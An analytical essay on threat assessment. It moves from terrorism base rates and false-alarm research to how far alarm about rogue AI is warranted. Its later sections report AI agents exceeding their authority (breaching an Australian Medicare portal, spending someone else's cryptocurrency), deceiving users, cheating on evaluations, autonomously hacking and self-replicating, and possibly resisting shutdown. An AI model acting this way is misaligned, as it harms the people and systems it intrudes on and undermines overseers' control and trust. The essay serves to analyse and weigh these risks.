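Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another such attack somewhere in the world between 2012 and 2021, if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. No single attack in those years killed as many people, although in June 2014 the Islamic State murdered more than 1,000 captured cadets near Tikrit in Iraq. One decade is too short to show whether the forecast was good. Their method treats attacks as independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, and they accept that this can't be strictly true. It also doesn't estimate the risk to any particular country or from any particular group, so a government can't use it to decide which group to worry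 about.

Heavy tails make low base rates less reassuring. Most new armed groups fail, but a base rate counts groups, not deaths. Imagine 100 groups, of which 95 kill 2 people each, 4 kill 100 each and one kills 3,000. An official who dismisses every group as minor will be wrong about only 5 of them, but those 5 cause about 95 percent of the deaths, and one of them causes more than 80 percent. The typical group kills 2 people, but the average is about 36, and the formula should use the average. A long period without a catastrophe is also less reassuring than it looks. If a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance each year, there is a 74 percent chance that 30 years will pass without one.

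This is the best argument against John Mueller's view that the terrorist threat is small. But it doesn't justify putting an arbitrary loss into the formula, and the losses from a response can have a heavy tail too. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied civil wars between 1946 and 2008. The median war killed 684 people in battle, while the largest killed more than a million. Fighting sometimes became 10 or even 100 times deadlier from one year to the next, about as often as it fell by the same factor, though the very largest civil wars tended to subside. Ignoring a small insurgency therefore risks a huge loss, but so does sending in the army. A government that plans a war assuming typical losses is making the same mistake as one that assumes every armed group will be typical.

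### Whether false alarms make people ignore later ones

If people stop listening after a few false alarms, each one does harm beyond the unneeded response. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false alarms, but the findings are mixed.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people, other things being equal. This is a large effect, but the study measured casualties, not whether people ignored warnings.

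Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people within a month of each event what they had done. In counties where the share of false alarms was 20 percentage points higher, the odds that someone had protected themselves were about a third lower. Yet people in these counties didn't think false alarms were any more common than people elsewhere did. About 65 percent of the sample rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most places more than half of all warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could destroy people's trust without their noticing, so the counties may have differed in some other way. The researchers themselves urged caution.

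Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no such effect. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people said they had taken action, and people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. But almost 90 percent of warnings, on average, were false in the places studied, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. The survey therefore provides little evidence about what happens when false alarms are less common.

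An experiment at the University of Washington avoids some of these problems. PreventionWeb describes it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and some groups received wrong advice more often than others. Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of a freeze helped more.

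People also seem to distinguish between kinds of false alarm. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41 percent described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35 percent as a warning without good cause. The second kind probably does more damage. In Carnation, Washington, where a siren had repeatedly gone off for no reason, a resident told Nautilus that next time she would wait to find out whether it was real.

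Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) conclude in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that people generally keep responding to warnings as long as they understand the reasons for them. They were writing after Wellington, New Zealand, evacuated hundreds of people in June 2026 because of forecasts of huge waves, which then did little damage. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) is less optimistic. It says that people become less likely to act on warnings about hazards with many false alarms, but it also thinks that openness helps agencies keep people's trust.

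If the cry-wolf effect is real, agencies should warn somewhat less often. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that when false alarms reduce compliance, the best threshold for a warning is higher than the simple formula implies. For example, suppose an agency warns of every possible storm and 27 of them are real. If only a third of people respond to each warning, the average person is protected from 9 storms. If the agency instead warns only of the 12 storms it is most confident about and 90 percent of people respond, the average person is protected from about 11.

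It is uncertain how far this applies to armed groups. Mobilising an army is far more disruptive than a family sheltering from a tornado for half an hour, and commanders remember who asked for the mobilisation, as David Elazar found after his false alarm in Israel in May 1973.

### Graded responses

Since each response has its own threshold, a government rarely has to choose between ignoring a threat and going to war over it. It can start with the least burdensome steps and go further only as the probability rises.

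The first step is usually to find out more. Suppose a warning system flags a group that has a 17 percent chance of being a serious threat. An attack would cost 100, and a crackdown would cost 10 and prevent 80 percent of the loss. Cracking down at once has an expected cost of 13.4, compared with 17 for doing nothing. But if an inquiry costs 1 and shows for certain whether the group is serious, inquiring first and cracking down only if necessary has an expected cost of 6.1.

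An inquiry is risky because the group may attack before it ends. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush and could be killed if it stops to investigate. In the calculation above, the inquiry is still the better choice unless a serious group has more than about a 60 percent chance of attacking before the inquiry ends. A real inquiry would be less reliable than the one assumed there, so the threshold would be lower. But armed groups usually take months to prepare a major attack, which gives governments more time to investigate than the impala has.

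Reversible steps should come next. If the alarm proves false, an agency can stop watching a suspect or send guards home, having spent little more than wages. An irreversible step needs a higher threshold because it also gives up the chance to learn more and choose differently. The American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army in 2003 and could not simply call the soldiers back once it saw the consequences. Before he was secretary of state, Colin Powell proposed a similar test for war, whose conditions included having exhausted peaceful means and having a plausible way out.

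Governments should decide in advance what will trigger each precaution and when it will end, because frightened officials find it hard to set limits and nobody wants to lift a precaution too soon. Ardid and colleagues suggest a rule for volcanoes in which the alert begins when the forecast passes a set level and ends once it has stayed below that level for several days. At Whakaari in New Zealand, this rule would have kept the alert on for only 118 of 1,645 days, and the alert would have been on before the 2019 eruption that killed 22 people. They recommend starting with a threshold that works reasonably well under many different assumptions about costs, then adjusting it as results come in. Eaves and colleagues add that the people affected should help choose the triggers, and that agencies should publish a review after each emergency.

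Expiry dates make governments reconsider, though they don't guarantee a change. After September 11, Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020. Congress also authorised the use of military force that autumn but set no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation more than twenty years later.

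Finally, analysts should never exaggerate a probability to win support for action. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is 3 percent likely and wants ministers to pay for guards, which are justified if the chance is at least 2 percent. Fearing that 3 percent will sound too small, the analyst tells them 30 percent. The ministers pay for the guards, but they also order an air strike, which the analyst never wanted and which is justified only if the chance is at least 25 percent. If they later discover the exaggeration and start dividing every estimate by ten, they will read the next honest estimate of 3 percent as 0.3 percent and do nothing. The analyst should have told them that the chance was 3 percent and that this was enough to justify guards because guards are cheap.

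## What the record implies for alarm about rogue AI

Analysts can estimate how likely an armed group is to attack by counting how many past groups did. Nobody can do this for rogue AI, because no AI system has yet escaped its operators and caused a disaster. But people have been making claims about dangerous AI for years, and researchers can now check some of those claims, including reassuring ones.

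### Alarms that came to little

In February 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in passable English. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Two computer science graduates then built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

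This alarm was about misuse by people, not rogue AI, but sceptics often cite it against later warnings. OpenAI had said it was unsure whether withholding the model was right and called the decision an experiment, so most of the inflation came from the headlines. The precaution also did little harm. People now use much stronger models to write spam in bulk, so the danger OpenAI worried about was real but arrived later than it thought.

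The drone story of 2023 is harder to defend. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator because the operator kept stopping it from destroying targets. The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may have been right, but people had believed they were hearing about a test, and a plausible story is much weaker evidence than a test result.

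In December 2024 four researchers at Fudan University announced that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They had told two models to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. Earlier that year a group of prominent scientists had proposed that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval and help, so the two models had arguably crossed that line. Critics replied that the test was too easy to show much danger, because the models already had access to their own files and to the computer the copy would run on, and did not have to break into anything. The experiment was sound, but thephrase "red line" suggested that the models could escape, and the researchers had no evidence of that.

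Other warnings proved right. In 2016, researchers including Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI systems would find ways to score well on a task without doing what their designers wanted. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Warnings like this one are easy to overlook when judging past alarms, because people tend not to remember them as alarms.

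### Forecasts that were too low

The best evidence on dismissals comes from people who wrote down probabilities in advance. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, whose participants included 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Three years later the institute checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known by then. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to the AI progress that occurred.

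| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems (MATH) | 9% | 21% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7% | 25% |
| Questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 20% | 44% |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse. They expected the gold medal score in 2035, and two companies' models achieved it in July 2025. These questions are better evidence than a list of famous mistakes because the institute chose them before anyone knew the answers. But there were only four, and anyone who underestimated AI in general would have got all of them wrong. The participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about every technology.

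People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. The institute found no clear relation between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how worried they were about extinction. The results are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than sceptics predict, but they don't show which extinction estimate is closer to the truth.

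Even specialists in dangerous capabilities have underestimated how fast AI is improving. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete on its own, based on how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too.

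### What AI agents did in 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks on their own, did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not find out until months later. In one case an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, an agent paid for something with someone else's cryptocurrency. In both cases the agent's written reasoning raised the question of whether the action was ethical, and the agent then went ahead.

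The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal exercise broke into a portal run by the agency Services Australia (TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026)). OpenAI noticed in mid-August and told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026)).

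These agents acted against their operators' intentions, and for a while nobody at OpenAI knew what they had done. That meets much of the definition of rogue AI. But in the cases Forlini describes in detail, the agents seem to have been trying too hard to finish an assigned task, and none tried to spread or to stay running. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating that the automated grader failed to detect. If so, the behaviour has an ordinary cause that developers can work on, though the behaviour could get worse as models become better at cheating.

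A wider list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from the AI evaluation group METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against a user's intentions. In 25, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone to some degree. METR says routine monitoring, where companies applied it, could have caught all 44. It also says it relies mostly on public reports and cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

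METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. OpenAI has since built much more capable models, so the reassuring conclusion about robustness may be out of date.

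### What the newest tests measured

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, took it over without human help in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

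Eight months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is a small sample, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would get a perfect score less than 5 percent of the time.

The test conditions also made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards are a good reason not to expect members of the public to repeat the result, but they are less reassuring about rogue AI, because a developer may run a model without them inside the company. The lack of a security team matters in both cases,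 since a real one might notice an intruder at some point in 15 hours. These models also still have limits. In tests on real software and hardware by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

The newest replication test answers the main criticism of the Fudan experiment. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse, and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Both copied Qwen, a smaller Chinese model, because they had no access to their own files. Qwen models copied themselves in up to 33 percent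 of runs. In one demonstration, a Qwen model copied itself to three more machines in turn, in three countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

Counting refusals lowers some of these figures considerably. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15 percent of all runs. The target computers were also easy to break into, each with a single simple weakness and no defences. Most importantly, the researchers had told the models to replicate, so the experiment measured what models can do if they try and gives very little evidence about whether one would try without being asked. Air and colleagues accept this, though they cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves when told they would be replaced.

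So by May 2026 models could do, at least against weak targets, what people had wrongly thought the Fudan result showed in 2024. Someone who had dismissed the danger because that claim was exaggerated would have had reason to reconsider in less than a year and a half.

### Who gains from alarm and who gains from calm

Benjamin Friedman argues that security agencies often benefit from the threats they describe. AI companies can too, but they can also benefit from playing a threat down. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But the company could face lawsuits or a ban if people thought its models were out of control, which gives it a reason to call incidents minor. It benefits most if the public thinks its technology is very powerful but safe in its hands.

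OpenAI's 19 cases embarrass the company, so there is little reason to doubt that they happened. But OpenAI publishes them under a voluntary framework that it announced in September, and it decides which cases to include. If it reported no new cases for a long time, that would be only weak evidence that none had occurred.

Safety groups have interests too. Palisade and METR depend on people believing that AI might be dangerous. METR also depends on AI companies for access, which gives it an opposing incentive. It admits that it let companies leave its assessment silently, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. AISI, a government institute, would find it harder to justify its budget if the danger faded, although it has also published a serious incident from its own testing. Sceptics also have reputations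 and organisations to protect. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who think slow institutions will limit the effects of AI, set out that view while announcing a new research organisation built around it.

Everyone has a motive, so pointing one out does little to show who is right. Looking for the mistakes that led people to exaggerate earlier threats is more useful, and at least two of them are easy to make with AI.

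One is the loose count. In 2002 newspapers turned a figure for everyone with "some sort of connection" to al-Qaeda into a figure for trained operatives. Forlini explains that researchers use "misalignment" for any failure to follow instructions as well as for actions nobody authorised, and headline writers then call such cases "rogue AI". Of METR's 44 incidents, 18 come from its own tests, and METR picked those 18 from more than 100 cases of cheating because they were the most interesting. Treating either set of cases as a count of AI systems that had tried to escape would repeat the newspapers' mistake.

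The other is using a vivid story in place of a probability estimate, as happened with the drone story. Political leaders can make this worse. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

Underreacting is just as easy as overreacting. AI companies can collect reports of a problem without anyone acting on them, as the FBI did before September 2001. People who laughed at the alarm about GPT-2 may also not listen to a better-founded warning.

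### How rogue AI differs from an armed group

Most new armed groups fail, which is a good reason for calm about any particular one. Rogue AI has no such base rate. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence, because capable agents have existed for only a few years. Even if the chance of a disaster had been 10 percent a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, four years without one would have been about 66 percent likely. The early years are especially weak evidence, since the models of 2022 could not have broken into a hardened network. This uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst, but it means that the most comforting argument about armed groups can't be applied to rogue AI.

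Speed is another reason for more alarm, since software can copy itself in an hour, while jihadists took years to spread across the Sahel. Whether copies multiply or die out depends on how many new ones each copy makes before someone stops it. In Palisade's test, copies that had already spread twice succeeded in about 6 percent of their attempts to spread again. The table starts with 100 copies and assumes this success rate stays the same.

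| Computers each copy attacks before someone stops it | New copies made by each copy | Copies in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | About 1 |
| 17 | 1.02 | About 120 |
| 30 | 1.8 | About 36,000 |

A modest difference in how fast defenders react therefore determines whether the copies remain a nuisance or spread widely. In practice, growth would slow much sooner than in the last row. Real computers are often better protected than Palisade's targets, and each Qwen copy needed at least one expensive processor of a kind found mostly in data centres. Few machines have one, and the owners of those that do would probably notice someone else using it.

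An armed group's members also disagree, desert and inform on one another. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so if one copy would misbehave in some situation, the others probably would too. The domino theorists were wrong partly because the countries they worried about did not all depend on one thing in this way. Shared training could also help defenders, since whatever stops one copy should stop the rest.

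Other differences favour less alarm, most importantly that people can measure what an AI system can do. The US government could not make al-Qaeda attempt an attack 12 times under controlled conditions, but AISI did roughly this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers can repeat a test until they know the success rate, then change one condition and run it again. They can also often read a model's reasoning, whereas photographs of a militia don't show what it has decided. This should make both threat inflation and underestimation easier to correct.

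These measurements have limits. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI has also found that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing it may use, so a low cap will make the model look weaker. Measurements also go out of date quickly. AISI found that models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, though it warned that this might not hold for the most recent advances. If it does, then soon after a laboratory measures a dangerous ability, people all over the world will be able to run a model with that ability, and nobody will be able to recall the copies.

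Defenders also have AI, which has no close parallel in the fight against armed groups. The British government is testing advanced models in its own cyber defence, according to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Downloadable models lag closed ones by a few months, so defenders have time to find and repair weaknesses with better tools than most attackers have, but they have to use it. OpenAI presumably had better AI than anyone whose systems its agents entered, yet took about two months to notice the Medicare breach.

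On balance, the differences between AI and armed groups are reasons to worry more about how fast things could go wrong with AI and less about how little people would know beforehand. Early investigation is therefore more useful for AI, because tests are informative and there may be little time to respond after something goes wrong.

### Panic, bottlenecks and loss of control

Sinha thinks the current alarm is largely a panic. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over public discussion at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. In September 2026 the triggers were a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha argues that fear of rogue minds mirrors utopian hype about AI, and that both rest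 on metaphors that mislead lawmakers.

The point about language is a good one, because "rogue" suggests a rebel with a cause and poorly describes an agent that takes data it shouldn't to finish a report. But repeated alarm is weak evidence of panic when the thing people fear keeps changing. For example, no AI agent had broken into a government system in 2023, but one had by September 2026.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) is harder to answer. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by how quickly people and organisations change than by AI's capabilities. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, of which making models safe is only one, and call society's resilience the most neglected. The paper develops Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet and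 objected to treating it as a separate species.

The argument Kapoor and his colleagues make about bottlenecks works well for AI's benefits but less well for attacks. A hospital has to retrain its staff and change its rules before AI helps many patients, but an agent that breaks into the hospital doesn't need it to adopt anything. Slow institutions may even make attacks worse, since they are also slow to repair their computers. Kapoor and his colleagues could rightly reply that this is why they emphasise resilience. But in that case, bottlenecks are a reason to hurry with defences rather than to think there is plenty of time.

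People who expect loss of control think the 2026 incidents are an early form of something much worse. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing its internal use of a model to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. But Mowshowitz writes that a model that gets around its restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously wouldn't want this, shows "the most classic alignment failure of all". Controls that make such incidents rarer would not remove the tendency behind them, so more capable models might then cause fewer but far larger failures.

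This forecast is coherent, and it should be assessed the same way as the domino theory. For humans to lose control, an AI system would have to act against its operators on a large scale, break into well-defended computers, run copies of itself there, keep those copies running despite attempts to shut them down, and gain enough power to do lasting harm. As with Eisenhower's five countries, the whole chain can be unlikely even if each step is likely, though a single large advance in capability could make several steps likely at once.

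The evidence is strongest for the second step, where tests show rapid progress, though only on networks without active defenders. The third step has good evidence for easy targets. On the fourth, METR's March assessment was reassuring but is already old. The first and last steps have the least evidence. The agents in the published cases mostly overstepped while pursuing tasks people had set them, and nobody has shown how an agent that survived on stolen computers would go on to overpower governments. A confident prediction of disaster needs to explain why those two steps are likely, while confidence in safety requires identifying which step will remain a barrier as models improve, and why.

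The two camps disagree more about the future than about policy. Sceptics wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with people who had published a scenario about superintelligence. According to a summary of the paper, both sides accept that nobody has worked out how to make AI reliably do what people want. They also agree that governments should keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, require developers to be open about their work, and arrange independent audits.

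### The costs of overreacting and of waiting

An excessive response to an armed group can anger people into joining it. A language model has no family or community to anger in this way, but alarm about AI can still increase the danger, because exaggerated claims about AI's power give governments a reason to race to build it. Such claims may do more to speed up a race than to stop it, since a president who believes that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything is unlikely to slow down for safety tests.

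Overreaction also has more ordinary harms. Strict limits on advanced models would take them away from people who use them to find and repair weaknesses. Harsh punishment for every disclosed incident would discourage companies from disclosing them. Australia had every right to be angry about the delay in the Medicare case, but if OpenAI had suffered more for reporting the breach than it would have for hiding it, the next company might say nothing. Penalising late reports and concealment makes more sense than penalising the report itself.

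Waiting is risky because AI changes faster than laws do. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 8 months, it will have grown eightfold by then, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, about 34-fold. In the faster case, a law written for the old models may not suit the new ones.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this objection to Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wants lawmakers to begin with transparency rules, which would supply evidence for stricter ones later, and warns that rushed rules can become "safety theater". The article replies that he also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years, which leaves little time for a second round of lawmaking. The objection is hard to answer if his forecast is right, but lawmakers could pass both stages at once and specify a test result that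 would bring the stricter rules into force.

How much the camps' disagreement matters depends on the response, because each response is worth its cost only above a certain chance of disaster. For example, a sceptic might put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.5 percent and a worrier might put it at 5 percent. A testing programme that costs $10 million and removes 1 percent of the risk is worth it above a chance of 0.01 percent, so both should support it. A worldwide halt that costs $1 trillion and removes half the risk is worth it only above 20 percent, so both should oppose it. They would disagree about spending $10 billion on safeguards that remove a tenth of the risk, which is worth it above 1 percent. For a danger that could kill everyone, the loss would be vastly larger and these thresholds much lower. People would then have to argue mostly about whether a response reduces the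 risk and whether it creates an equally terrible one elsewhere.

### Rules for alarm about AI

When companies report incidents, they should also publish the total number of runs. OpenAI's 19 cases would be about 1 in 500,000 if they came from 10 million runs, but about 1 in 500 if they came from 10,000. When agents in an AISI exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, AISI reported that the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. Readers can therefore judge how unusual the behaviour was, which they cannot do from METR's list of 44.

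A low rate of misbehaviour can also amount to many incidents. OpenAI used a monitoring system to review tens of millions of records of its coding agents' work, and each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour affected less than 1 percent of them, according to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. But 0.5 percent of 10 million records would be 50,000. Companies should therefore report both the rate and the number of incidents, along with an estimate of how many their monitors miss.

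Reports should also cover near misses, because these are much more common than disasters and can reveal a trend before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. It treats enforcement and the anonymity of reporters as choices for a system's designers. Timing also matters, because a firm deadline for a first notice, even an incomplete one, would have spared Australia most of the weeks-long wait between OpenAI's discovery and its email.

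People who make forecasts about AI should give numbers and dates so that others can score them. METR's expectation that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust "in the coming months" was sensible but is hard to score. A warning about the end of the decade can be scored, but too late to be useful. A better question would be whether, by the end of 2027, an AI system will copy itself onto a stranger's computer without being told to. Suppose the worried camp says 60 percent and the sceptics say 5 percent. If it happens, someone who had trusted the two camps equally should trust the worried camp 12 times as much as the sceptics. If it doesn't, they should trust the sceptics about 2.4 times as much as the worried camp. It would take many such questions, perhaps twenty, to learn a lot about which camp forecasts better.

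Governments and companies should also decide in advance which measured capability will trigger which precaution. These triggers are only an illustration:

| Result of a test | Response |
|---|---|
| A model takes over a secure network that nobody is defending | Monitor every internal run and warn defenders |
| It does the same while a security team is trying to stop it | Keep it off the live internet and require outside review before staff use it |
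| It copies itself to well-defended computers and survives attempts to remove it | Stop running it until someone shows that it can be contained |

GPT-6.2 Astra has already reached the first row. OpenAI now monitors all of its training and evaluation runs and has cut them off from the live internet, but Forlini reports that it did so in response to incidents. A trigger based on tests might have prompted these changes before an agent reached Medicare. Each precaution should also have a review date, because one that made sense for a new model may be pointless once defenders have caught up.

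On replication, the developers have moved in the opposite direction. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI also moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. These changes may be reasonable, since a model that can't hack can't spread far, and OpenAI still rates its models' hacking ability. But both companies loosened their rules while models were getting better at replicating. They should say what result would make them restore those rules.
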